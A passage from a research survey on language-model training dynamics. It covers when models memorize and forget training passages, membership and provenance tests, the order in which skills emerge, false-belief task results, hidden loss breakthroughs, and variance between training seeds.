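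Their results contradict the Pythia finding. Every group of passages showed some immediate memorization, and it was strongest early in training, when the learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the weights) was high. Memorization of each group then faded, leveling off about 25,000 steps after the model trained on it. By step 95,000, it was too small to detect for many groups and largest for the most recent ones. Larger models memorized more and kept it longer, while the 70M model kept nothing detectable. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large updates early in training overwrite older information, while small updates later leave more of it in place. They would also put sensitive text early in training, but their reason is that the model is likely to forget it.

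Traces of training order also remain after someone else trains the model further. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to test whether a model derives from another developer's model. The original developer measures the log-probability that the suspect model gives to each of her training examples, then calculates the rank correlation between these values and the order in which she trained on the examples. If she shuffled her data, an unrelated model can match her order only by chance, and the test gives the exact probability of such a match.

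Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance was at most about one in a hundred million. As a control, they tested the Pythia 6.9B model trained on the ordinary Pile against the training order of the 6.9B model trained on the deduplicated Pile, and the correlation was close to zero. Scores for individual passages were noisy, and the trend became clear only over many passages, which helps explain why researchers could overlook it.

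### Passages planted on purpose

Pythia's data contains whatever its compilers collected, so a passage that the model memorizes may also be simpler than others or appear more often. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by planting passages in the training data. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in pairs, on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. One model in each pair saw only web text, while the other also saw planted book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions. They randomly chose whether each planted text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Before training, they removed 7,540 documents that matched the planted texts, so that these counts would be accurate. The planted text made up only 0.08% of the 100-billion-token corpus.

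To study timing, they trained six more 1B models on 100 billion tokens and planted the texts only during one quarter or one half of the run. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them, and earlier checkpoints show it forgot them once the copies stopped. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the finished model had memorized more than a model with copies spread over the whole run. Because these models differ only in when the texts were planted, they give stronger evidence about timing than a correlation in Pythia's data. But there is only one 1B model per window, and Lesci and colleagues' results suggest larger models would forget less.

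Corpus size also affects memorization. With the same number of copies, the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than the one trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. It is consistent with forgetting, because a larger corpus puts more unrelated text between the copies.

### A forgetting curve for OLMo 2

The most detailed data on how fast a model forgets come from a partial rerun of OLMo 2 1B. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the model's 50-billion-token mid-training stage from Ai2's own starting checkpoint. They used the same data in the same order, but replaced about 0.2% of the training sequences with documents of their own. These documents came from pairs matched by source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair went into training. Ai2's released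 run, which had not trained on the planted documents, served as the comparison. The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had never trained on before, with one document from each pair planted once.

At the end of the stage, a single exposure had raised a document's log-probability by an average of 0.022 per token compared with its held-out partner. The effect is real, since the planted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, but it is small and uneven. When Banaei and colleagues set a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of held-out documents, they caught only 3.8% of the planted ones. Proving that a model trained on a particular document is therefore hard, even with a nearly ideal comparison model. It is much easier to prove this for a collection, because 13 matched pairs were enough to detect the effect 80% of the time.

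The finished checkpoint gives a misleading picture of forgetting. A document planted at update 2,000 of the stage's 23,852 was about as detectable at the end as one planted at update 20,000, so it looks as if the model forgot nothing. When they scored every document on the 24 checkpoints saved during the stage, they found that the effect was near zero until the model trained on the document, then jumped and decayed:

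| Updates since the model trained on the document | Tokens trained on since then | Share of the peak effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 2 to 4 billion | 68% |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 8 to 13 billion | 39% |
| 12,000 to 16,000 | 25 to 34 billion | 19% |

These shares are upper bounds because the first checkpoint came an average of 495 updates after the model trained on a document, and the effect had begun to fade by then.

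The early documents look about as strong as the late ones at the end because two opposite effects cancel out. The learning rate fell to zero over the stage, so documents planted in the first 4,000 updates had a much higher peak (0.084 per token) than those planted after update 20,000 (0.022). But the early documents kept only 21% of their peak, while the late ones kept 82%, which left both groups at about 0.018. Lesci and colleagues found a recency effect, probably because their analysis stopped at step 95,000 of 143,000, when Pythia's learning rate was still well above its final value and the model had just made sizable updates on the latest passages. Whether late text has an advantage in the finished model therefore depends on the learning-rate schedule as well as the data order.

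Held-out arXiv papers, which the model never trained on, also gained 0.042 per token when other arXiv papers were planted. That is more than the 0.023 that a planted paper gained over its partner. If Banaei and colleagues had compared planted papers with held-out Wikipedia pages instead, they would have mistaken much of this general gain for memorization. Lesci and colleagues' method carries the same risk if the trained and held-out passages come from different kinds of text.

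They then put both models through Ai2's full post-training recipe, with the same data and seeds. After SFT, the average effect was 70% of its size before post-training. It was 90% after DPO and 89% after RL, at the step that corresponds to the released assistant. Most of the average effect therefore remained, but post-training changed which documents showed it, since the effect on each pair after RL correlated only 0.32 with the effect before post-training. The AUC for telling planted documents from held-out ones fell from 0.77 to 0.70.

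### Why Pythia's test missed the effect

Lesci and colleagues suspect that their result differs from Pythia's because of the different measures and statistics, and the later experiments support this. A gain of 0.022 per token makes a 32-token continuation about twice as probable (e^(0.022 × 32) ≈ 2). A model that had a one-in-a-million chance of writing those 32 tokens now has a two-in-a-million chance and still fails the exact test, so the test result would change only for a passage that was already close to passing. But in the OLMo 2 experiment the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, reaching 0.73 per token for 32 copies, which makes a 32-token continuation more than ten billion times as probable.

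Hubble shows the same gap between measures within one model. The 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens gave Wikipedia passages planted four times a significantly higher probability than unplanted passages, but exact continuation showed no difference until 16 copies. In the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens, the loss distinguished planted passages of little-known books from unplanted ones with an AUC of 0.54 for one copy, 0.56 for four, 0.73 for 16 and 0.996 for 64.

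The passages that pass an exact test are therefore mostly ones that appear many times, so they have no single position in training. A license notice in the batch for step 5,000 probably appears in hundreds of later batches too, so the position recorded for it in the Pythia analysis is weak evidence of when the model learned it. Removing near-duplicate documents doesn't fully solve this, because short passages also recur in documents that are otherwise different. These repeated passages would make it hard to detect any effect of position on passages that appear only once.

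### Repeated passages and rare ones

Some memorized passages are rare, though, and they may survive for a different reason. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compares memorized passages in Pythia that appear more than five times in the training data ("recitation") with those that appear five times or fewer ("recollection"). Each kind has a comparison group of passages that appear about as often but that the finished model can't continue exactly. Each of the four groups has 32 passages.

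Their method splits the change in a passage's loss at one training step into a contribution from each training example in the batch:

contribution of z to the loss on x = −‖Φ(x)‖ · ‖u(z)‖ · cos(Φ(x), u(z))

Φ(x) is the gradient of the loss on passage x, averaged along the step. It points in the direction in weight space in which that loss rises fastest. The other vector, u(z), is example z's part of the update that the training program subtracts from the weights. The contribution is larger if the loss on x is sensitive to changes in the weights or if z moves the weights a lot. The cosine between the two vectors, called alignment, determines the direction of the effect. Training on z lowers the loss on x if the cosine is positive, raises it if negative, and leaves it unchanged if zero, even though the weights move.

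The groups differed mainly in alignment. In Pythia 1B, the alignment between a passage and its own update was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for passages the model didn't memorize. Each exposure to a memorized passage therefore lowered the loss on that passage more effectively. Alignment with the rest of the training data turned negative for recited passages from step 256 and kept falling, while for recollected passages it stayed near zero. On this account, other training keeps damaging the model's memory of a recited passage and repeated copies restore it, whereas a recollected passage needs few copies because other training hardly changes the weights in the directions that matter for it.

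This account fits the results from Hubble, where the model forgot planted texts once copies stopped appearing in training, but the measurements behind it are indirect. Pythia's developers did not release the optimizer's internal state, so Eichin and colleagues simulated one update at each checkpoint, using a batch from the end of the training data with the test passages added. The actual exposures during training may have had somewhat different effects from the simulated ones.

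They also report that memorized passages had a lower loss than the comparison groups very early, from step 256 for recited passages and from step 1,000 for recollected ones. Memorization cannot explain most of this early gap for recollected passages. Step 1,000 is 0.7% of the run, so if a passage appears at most five times at random points, the chance that the model had trained on it by then is under 4%. The most likely explanation is that these passages are easier to predict. The study cannot confirm this because it has no held-out copy of each passage, which Banaei and colleagues' matched pairs provided.

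Eichin and colleagues took their memorized passages from an existing list for Pythia, but when they repeated the exact test, between 10% and 20% of the passages failed. Only a small fraction of tokens differed, which they attributed to small numerical differences between computers. Such differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and one wrong token is enough to fail a test that requires 32 correct tokens in a row.

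### Forecasting which passages a model will memorize

A developer with a few sensitive documents in the training data would like to know, before paying for the whole run, whether the model will memorize them. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested two ways to predict this for Pythia 12B with less compute than the full run. One uses the passages memorized by a smaller, fully trained Pythia model, and the other uses the passages memorized by an early checkpoint of the 12B model.

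They scored the forecasts by precision, the share of forecast passages that the finished 12B model memorized, and recall, the share of memorized passages that were forecast. Recall matters more to this developer, because a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run, while a missed passage leads to an expensive model that may leak private text. The table orders some of their results by compute, measured roughly as the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, as a share of the full 12B run.

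| Forecast from | Approximate cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 70M model | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| Finished 1.4B model | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 12B checkpoint after 23 million sequences | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| Finished 2.8B model | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 12B checkpoint after 44 million sequences | 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
| Finished 6.9B model | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B checkpoint after 85 million sequences | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
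| 12B checkpoint after 126 million sequences | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

If a model trained with less compute has memorized a passage, the 12B model almost certainly will too. If it hasn't, the developer learns much less, since even the finished 6.9B model missed a fifth of the passages the 12B model memorized. An earlier draft of the paper reported substantially higher recall for the partly trained checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. In the corrected figures, a smaller finished model has higher recall than a 12B checkpoint that took similar compute, at least in the middle of the table. Biderman and colleagues conclude more cautiously that checkpoints and much smaller models are similarly ineffective once compute is taken into account.

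A model often does not memorize a passage at the step where the passage appears in the data. By the earliest checkpoint, the model had trained on the first 23 million sequences, and this comparison covers only those. Half of the sequences in this set that the finished model memorized did not yet pass the test at that checkpoint. The model became able to recite them later, perhaps because it trained on more copies or because it became better at predicting text in general. About 8% of the sequences that did pass at that checkpoint no longer passed at the end of training.

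They advise developers with a limited budget to train a small model on as much of the data as they can afford and to put the sensitive passages first. This advice relies on the Pythia finding that a passage's position in the training order makes no difference to whether it is memorized. If models forget early text, as Hubble suggests, the small model might forget the sensitive passages by the end of its run, and the developer would wrongly conclude that they were safe. The small model's results would be a more reliable forecast if the passages came at a similar point in both runs.

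The overall rise and fall of memorization during training is easier to predict than which passages a model will memorize. Lesci and colleagues found that the overall pattern in the 12B model could be predicted from models as small as 410M. Eichin and colleagues used their alignment measures to predict which passages would be memorized, and did so better than with the loss alone, especially early in training and in larger models. They tested 128 passages, half of which the model had memorized, but a developer would have to find a small number of memorized passages among millions. At that scale, even a low rate of false alarms would produce far more wrong warnings than right ones.

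## The order in which capabilities appear

Researchers find the order in which a model acquires skills by running many small tests on each checkpoint and comparing when the model starts to pass each one. They can't trace a skill such as forming plurals to a particular batch, as they can a memorized passage, because almost every batch contains examples of it. If different models acquire skills in a similar order, a developer can tell which skill should come next in a run and notice when one is late.

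### From single words to longer patterns

A model's earliest predictions resemble simple word counts. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram model predicts the next word from counts in a corpus:

P(w | previous n−1 words) = count(those words followed by w) / count(those words)

If a corpus contains "a cup of" 1,000 times and "a cup of tea" 200 times, the 4-gram probability of "tea" after "a cup of" is 20%. A 1-gram model uses no context, only how common each word is, so even after "a cup of" it gives "the" a higher probability than "tea".

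Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, measured how closely language models' predictions follow the n-gram statistics of their training data over the course of training. They took about 78,000 words, each in a sentence that appears in none of the models' training data, and recorded the log-probability that every checkpoint gave to each word. They then calculated each word's n-gram probabilities, for n from 1 to 5, in each model's training corpus. The correlation with single-word frequency peaks first, then the correlation with pairs, then triples, and so on. As the correlation with longer n-grams rises, the correlation with shorter ones falls, and it falls further in larger models.

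The pattern held across 1,418 checkpoints. Some came from Pythia models of 14M to 12B parameters, including the extra seeds in PolyPythias, and some from two sizes of GPT-2 trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Michaelov and colleagues trained the other 18 models to test the role of architecture. They used six seeds for each of three designs and trained all 18 on the same text at the same steps. The designs were Pythia's transformer, which can use all earlier tokens directly, and Mamba and RWKV, which process text in sequence and carry forward a compressed summary. From step 80 onward, the models' word log-probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more, even between different designs. These 18 models have only 130M to 169M parameters and were trained on about 2 billion tokens, so the evidence for Mamba and RWKV covers only small models at the start of training.

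Michaelov and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts a model's log-probability for a word from the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and how similar in meaning it is to the words before it. When word frequency mattered most, these three measures together explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The fit then dropped as 5-gram probability came to matter more than frequency, but it stayed above 50% for every model after the first training steps. It dropped most in the largest Pythia models, which at the same stage were pulling ahead of the small ones on standard benchmarks. Much of what people value in a language model is therefore probably in the behavior that these measures don't explain.

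The models went through the phases in the same order but at different points in training. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, while the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes entered later than the smaller. The amount of text doesn't explain the timing either, since the OpenWebText models generally reached the phases in fewer steps than Pythia despite training on about a quarter as many tokens per step.

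Grammatical word forms also appear early. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* compared the probabilities models gave to right and wrong endings, such as "books." and "book." after "I love". The full stop is included because "I love book" could continue as "I love book clubs". Pythia models began to improve at this by about 100 million training tokens and leveled off between 1 and 10 billion, when they gave the right form roughly 30 times the probability of the wrong one. The paper also tracked how similar each word's internal representation was to its representation in the final checkpoint. That similarity started rising only after 1 billion tokens and leveled off after 100 billion, so the paper concludes that models acquire word forms before meanings. However, the two measures aren't comparable. Similarity to the final checkpoint is highest at the end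 by construction, so it would look late even if the model had long been using the word's meaning correctly.

### A similar order of skills across families

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* extends the comparison from word counts to 91 small tasks. It proposes the "Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis", that models acquire skills in a stable order, with simple skills coming before the combinations built from them. The main comparison covers ten models: OLMo 2 at 1B, 7B and 13B, OLMo 3 7B, LLM360's Amber and Crystal, and four Pythia models from 410M to 12B. It uses about 20 checkpoints of each model, taken from the first trillion tokens of training, or from the whole run for Pythia. A skill counts as having appeared when the model reaches 80% accuracy.

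| Rough order | Kind of task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest | Copying a string, resolving a simple pronoun | gTpigTHK → gTpigTHK |
| Early | Changing case | b → B |
| Middle | Changing word forms | run → running |
| Later | Translation and other tasks that need knowledge | hello → bonjour |
| Last, or never | Harder reasoning and most combined tasks | 3 + 4, then multiply by 2 → 14 |

The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Amber and Crystal correlated at 0.87 despite their different training data. Size seems to matter more than family. OLMo 2 1B correlated more strongly with Pythia 1.4B (0.92) than with OLMo 2 13B (0.72), and the weakest correlation was between OLMo 2 13B and Pythia 410M (0.64).

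Part of the agreement comes from tasks that models never learn, because the researchers put all of a model's unlearned tasks in one shared position at the end of its order. If two small models fail the same 30 tasks, all 30 count as agreement, even though neither model has an onset to compare. This may help explain why the orders for models of similar size match so closely.

Some tests are also very short. Each of the three basic logic tests has only 12 questions, which appear to be true-or-false. A model that guesses has a 1.9% chance of getting at least 10 right and passing the 80% threshold. If it guessed independently at each of 20 checkpoints, it would have about a one-in-three chance of passing at least once. At the 50% threshold, which the researchers also tried, a guessing model would pass at any given checkpoint 39% of the time. Requiring three passes in a row, as one of their variants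 does, largely fixes this problem, but the earlier objections about relative thresholds and answer length still apply.

Thirty-eight of the tasks combine simpler ones, so the skills each should need are known. One is to give the "-ing" form of a verb in capitals (run → RUNNING). The hypothesis is that a combined task never appears before its parts. This held in 54 of the 76 cases counted. In 19 cases the combined task appeared before one of its parts, and in three it appeared before both. All three involve the task of giving the first letter. The example for that task on its own has a whole sentence as input ("the cat went up the tree" → t), while the combined tasks require the first letter of a single word. The standalone task may therefore be harder than the step the combination requires. The 54 cases also include ties, and with checkpoints this far apart, a task and its parts can easily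 first appear at the same checkpoint.

The last part of the hypothesis concerns the models' internals. Averaging a model's activations at the last token before the answer, over prompts of one task that it answers correctly, gives a function vector, which captures what those activations have in common. For each of 26 combined tasks, the researchers predicted the accuracy curve as a mixture of the other tasks' curves, giving more weight to tasks with similar function vectors. The predicted curves matched the shape of the real ones well, with an average r² between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. In OLMo 2 7B, r² was 0.99 for translating French to English in capitals but only 0.51 for English to French in capitals.

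These predictions got worse when the mixture could include only simple tasks. The average error grew by 13.5 percentage points of accuracy, to between 19 and 32 points, while r² fell much less and even rose for two models. Because r² here measures only the shape of a curve and not its height, the simple tasks seem to show roughly when a combined task will improve but not how well the model will do it. The method also can't forecast a skill that no model has yet, because it needs the other tasks' scores at every checkpoint and correct answers to the left-out task before there is a function vector to compare. A researcher could use it to fill in the history of a skill without testing that skill at every checkpoint.

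### Frequent terms and better answers

How often a topic appears in the training data might also affect when a model becomes good at it. In the first Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues tested this with arithmetic and trivia. They asked each checkpoint questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", with first numbers from 0 to 99 and second numbers from 1 to 50. They compared the average accuracy for each first number with how often that number had appeared in the data up to that checkpoint. For trivia, they counted the training passages that mention all the important names in a question and its answer. Pythia's data order is public, so they could count separately for each checkpoint.

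Biderman and colleagues found that after about step 65,000, or 45% of the way through training, the accuracy of models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to correlate with how often task-relevant terms appeared in the training data. They did not find the correlation at earlier checkpoints, and it was largely absent from smaller models. They call this a "significant phase change". In multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most frequent tenth of the numbers and the rarest tenth widened as training went on.

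The evidence for when the correlation appears is weaker than the evidence that it exists. Models below 1 billion parameters answered few questions correctly, even with up to 16 worked examples in the prompt. A model that gets nearly everything wrong has accuracy close to zero on both frequent and rare terms, so its results can't show a correlation. Step 65,000 may therefore be when the larger models became good enough at these tests for an existing advantage on frequent terms to be visible. Both tests also count only exact answers as correct, so a gradual rise in the probability of the right answer could look like a sudden change.

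Later work supports the effect of frequency but not the late start. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compares six OLMo checkpoints between steps 5,000 and 400,000 and finds that the model was more likely to recall facts that appeared more often in the pretraining data. This relationship was already present early in pretraining and grew stronger over time, which fits the widening gap in Pythia.

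Frequency can matter earlier still when a model relies on it instead of the facts. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) studies questions such as which of two countries is larger or which of two people was born later. Because the first public checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B comes only after about 3 billion tokens, the model was trained from scratch for 1,000 steps and tested every 200. On comparisons like these, a frequency heuristic described the model's answers best at all five checkpoints. This differs from the Pythia effect, in which frequent terms go with more correct answers, but it shows that a 1B model can be sensitive to frequency more than 100 billion tokens before the Pythia date.

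*LMEnt* (2025), a suite for tracing facts from the pretraining data into a model, counts every mention of a person or place, which is more accurate than counting matching strings. Its models recalled frequent facts better, but frequency alone did not determine what they learned and forgot. It also mattered when a fact was introduced, and the models learned the most in the last stretch of training, when the learning rate was lowest. Predicting whether a model will recall a fact therefore requires both its count and its position in training, but the Pythia correlation uses only the count.

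### False beliefs in OLMo 2 and Pythia

Some abilities appear only after training on far more text. Psychologists use the false-belief task to test whether children understand that other people can be wrong, and researchers have adapted it for language models. In one story, David puts wine in the garage and leaves, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is away. A reader who keeps track of what David knows expects him to look in the garage. In the matching true-belief story, David watches Marta move the wine, so he should look in the fridge.

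Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used 192 versions of such stories. Half end with a verb of belief ("David thinks the wine is in the") and half with an action ("David goes to get the wine from the"). The score depends only on whether the model gives the original or the new place the higher probability, so the test works on base models. They tested checkpoints of OLMo 2 at 1B, 7B and 13B and of Pythia models up to 12B.

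Neither model size nor the amount of training text was enough on its own for a model to improve. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance, as did OLMo 2 1B, despite training on 4 trillion tokens. Only OLMo 2 7B and 13B improved, late in pretraining. In the statistical analysis, more text helped larger models more (an interaction coefficient of 0.07, with a standard error of 0.008). Comparing the suites can't isolate the effect of the amount of text, because they also differ in data and design, but these differences don't affect a rise across the checkpoints of a single OLMo 2 model.

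Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested OLMo 2 checkpoints on the same stories to find when performance rose. OLMo 2 passed 80% on a grammar benchmark after 0.05% of its training tokens, but did better than chance on false beliefs only after 12.5%. (They describe this as 25 times longer, but the percentages differ by a factor of 250.) For a run of 4 trillion tokens, 12.5% is 500 billion, which is more than the 300 billion in the whole Pythia run, so the Pythia models may have stopped training before the ability would have appeared. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also searched the OLMo 2 training data and found none of the test stories in it.

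Their scores at the end of pretraining show what the ability consists of. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its headings include the wording of the question because the wording changes the result. The "gap" columns, calculated from their scores, show how much more often, in percentage points, the model names the original place in false-belief stories than in true-belief stories. A model whose answers don't depend on what David knows has a gap of zero, however well it does on one kind of story.

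| OLMo 2 | False belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "goes to get" | Gap | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "thinks" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 77% | 2 | 29% | 75% | 4 |
| 7B | 4% | 100% | 4 | 56% | 69% | 25 |
| 13B | 54% | 90% | 44 | 94% | 19% | 13 |
| 32B | 83% | 75% | 58 | 98% | 35% | 33 |

With "thinks", the 13B model answers 94% of false-belief stories correctly, compared with 83% for people. But it also wrongly names the original place in 81% of the stories in which David saw the wine move. Most of its success comes from a tendency to pick the original place after the word "thinks". Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the model learned this from ordinary usage, since people often write "he thinks" when the belief is mistaken. To support this, they took the difference between OLMo 2 7B Instruct's activations for "thinks" stories and "goes to get" stories,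 and added it to the model's activations. This raised its accuracy on false-belief stories with "goes to get" and lowered it on the matching true-belief stories.

The trajectory has the same ambiguity. Near the end of pretraining, Rivière and colleagues saw OLMo 2 13B improve suddenly on false-belief stories with an action verb, while its accuracy on true-belief stories with "thinks" dropped just as suddenly. In both cases, the model was naming the original place more often. If they had tested only false-belief stories, they could have interpreted this shift as the model learning to reason about beliefs. In the table, though, the gap for the action verb grows with model size, so the larger models also use some information about what David saw.

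Post-training raised scores on some kinds of story and lowered them on others, so an average over all the stories would hide the losses. Rivière and colleagues found that after SFT and DPO, OLMo 2 13B improved markedly on false-belief stories with the action verb but changed little on stories with "thinks". In a regression that Kouwenhoven and colleagues fitted to 17 models from six families, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.4 times as high for instruction-tuned versions as for base models, and about 2.1 times as high for versions trained for reasoning. The reasoning versions did worse, however, on false-belief stories with the action verb. Post-training also clearly lowered OLMo 2 32B's scores on true-belief stories.

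Rivière and colleagues also tested whether the model could follow the plain facts of a story before it could follow beliefs. They added questions about where the object was at the start and the end and who had put it in each place. OLMo 2 13B generally learned to report the locations before it did well on the belief questions, as one would expect if the second skill builds on the first. But throughout pretraining it was biased toward naming Marta, who moved the object, even when asked who had put it in its original place. It also tended to answer that Marta "thinks" the object is where it used to be, although she had moved it. The model must therefore have some way to predict David's search without consistently tracking who did what, which the order of onsets alone would not have revealed.

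### Abrupt gains under a smooth loss

Developers mostly follow a training run through its average loss, which falls smoothly after the early steps. If skills appear at particular times, we might expect to see sudden drops in the curve. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that many such drops occur but averaging hides them.

A smooth loss curve could be the sum of many sudden drops. Suppose one kind of example accounts for 0.1% of all tokens and the loss on it falls from 6 to 2 between two checkpoints. The average loss falls by 0.004, which is too small to see on a graph where the loss is around 2.5. If the loss on 100 such kinds of example drops this much, each at a different time, the average falls smoothly by 0.4 in total.

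Researchers need to know which examples belong together to find the hidden drops, but they usually don't. Kangaslahti and colleagues developed a method called POLCA to find these groups. During training, the weights move mostly within a small set of directions. POLCA splits the change in an example's loss into the parts that come from movement along each direction, then groups examples whose losses change in similar ways. Eichin and colleagues' method, described earlier for memorized passages, splits the change by training example instead. One example may improve along two directions at different times, so its own loss can also look smooth until the parts are separated.

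POLCA was tested on synthetic arithmetic and on English text, and in both it found groups that corresponded to interpretable gains in ability. The arithmetic test is important because grouping examples by when they improve will produce groups that improve together, even from noise. The researcher designed the arithmetic data, so the groups can be compared with skills known to be in it, whereas in ordinary text someone has to judge whether a group represents a skill, which is easier to get wrong.

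These findings are compatible with the argument that many sudden jumps are artifacts of all-or-nothing scoring, but a sharp drop in one group's loss can't be such an artifact because loss is a continuous score. A smooth average loss doesn't show that every skill develops gradually. Testing whether a particular skill develops gradually requires examples of that skill, a continuous score and closely spaced checkpoints.

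### What a shared order can show

Different models could acquire capabilities in a similar order for several reasons. One is that learning to predict text produces the order. Michaelov and colleagues found the same n-gram phases in three architectures and two corpora, which supports this explanation, and they suggest that the prediction task may be the decisive factor. A simple reason to expect this is that a model gets evidence about the frequency of "tea" whenever the word occurs, but learns what follows "a cup of" only when that much rarer phrase occurs.

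The case is weaker for the 91 tasks. All ten models are transformers trained mostly on English text and code and evaluated on the same tests, so the similarity between them may reflect which tests are hard more than the order of learning. The order held in Amber and Crystal despite a different balance of text and code. None of these studies changed the data enough to test whether the order could be reversed, for instance by including plenty of arithmetic and almost no translation.

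The order in which skills appear also does not show that one depends on another. Models learn to uppercase text before they learn to translate into capitals, but they also learn nearly every other easy task first, including ones that translation doesn't use. Showing dependence would require an intervention. For example, researchers could fork a training run, include text that teaches the simpler skill in only one fork, and check whether the other fork learns the combined skill later. Similarly, induction heads, which are parts of a model that continue patterns found earlier in its input, form only after the model has learned n-grams, but this order alone does not show that they depend on n-grams.

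Developers can still use a shared order of skills to monitor training. If a new run has learned to translate but can't change the case of a letter, something is probably wrong with the data or the test. Developers can't use the order to predict when a skill will appear, because the number of tokens needed varies with model size, data and learning rate. A model may also lose a skill after learning it. Wen and colleagues saw some of OLMo 3 32B's test scores collapse and recover during pretraining.

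## Sudden reversals between checkpoints and differences between seeds

A trajectory usually comes from one training run, tested at a limited number of checkpoints. A new seed might produce a different curve, and scores at the untested checkpoints might be far from the line on the graph. Both risks are modest on ordinary benchmarks. But on tests where a simple pattern points to the wrong answer, one large model's score went from 81% to 0% and back within a span of 1% of its pretraining.

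### Ten runs of the same model

Each original Pythia model comes from a single seed. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine more runs at each of five sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters, for a total of ten seeds per size. The new runs use the same code, settings and corpus, but each has a new seed, which also changes how documents are packed into batches. For the 160M model, they also released three runs that change only the data order and three that change only the initial weights.

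The seed made little difference to average accuracy. On the benchmarks these small models could do at all, almost all runs of the same size began to improve around step 1,000 and ended with similar scores. Drops in accuracy also recurred across runs. At every size except 410M, accuracy fell at some point between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Van der Wal and colleagues link this to a known weakness of small models late in training. A single run could not have shown whether such a drop was an accident.

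Runs agreed much less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer and c is the share on which they would match by chance. From about step 10,000 to the end of training, κ stayed near 0.5. On a test with four options and c = 25%, that means the same answer on about 63% of questions. Two runs with equal accuracy can therefore differ on more than a third of their answers. These are small models that get many questions wrong, which leaves more room for disagreement than there would be in a model that gets most of them right.

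Two of the fifty runs went badly. Seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model had spikes in training loss, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size on at least one benchmark. To look for warning signs, van der Wal and colleagues calculated 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size and spread, at every checkpoint and fitted a statistical model that assigns each checkpoint to one of five states. The stable runs passed through the states in order. The two failed runs entered the third state too early, never moved on to the fourth in the normal way, and later fell back to earlier states.

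This departure began long before the scores fell, but it was of little use for forecasting, because predicting final accuracy reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. The method also detects breakdowns better than ordinary differences between runs. The number of checkpoints a run spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final accuracy among the 410M runs, two of which had failed, but only 3% among the 160M runs, none of which had.

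For a study with one run, these results are mostly reassuring about the shape of the average curve. But a researcher who had only a failed 410M run might have concluded that models of this size lose their abilities late in training. The failure rate is uncertain, since two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. PolyPythias also stops at 410M parameters, so it can't show how often larger models fail.

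In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7B models for 210 billion tokens, with the same data in the same order but different initial weights. The standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.2 points on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions, to 2.2 points on COPA, which has 100. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, it was 0.8 points, so two single runs would have to differ by more than about 2.2 points (1.96 × √2 × 0.8) before we could rule out the seed as the explanation at the 95% confidence level. Changing the data order as well might increase the variation.

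In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten 1B models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. The benchmarks whose scores varied most between seeds also varied most over the final checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). The paper suggests using this checkpoint-to-checkpoint variation as a less expensive substitute for extra seeds. On ARC Challenge, the scores of a 1B model's last 30 checkpoints covered a range of 1.7 points, although the model was hardly improving by then.

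A range like that can reverse a small result. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a model learns better if it trains on artificial data before ordinary text. It reports a gain of 2.93 points on a grammar benchmark for one 500M model at step 10,000. The average over six checkpoints between steps 5,000 and 10,000 was a loss of 0.28 points, and the model trained on artificial data first scored higher at only two of the six.

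### Six tests that separate a pattern from a rule

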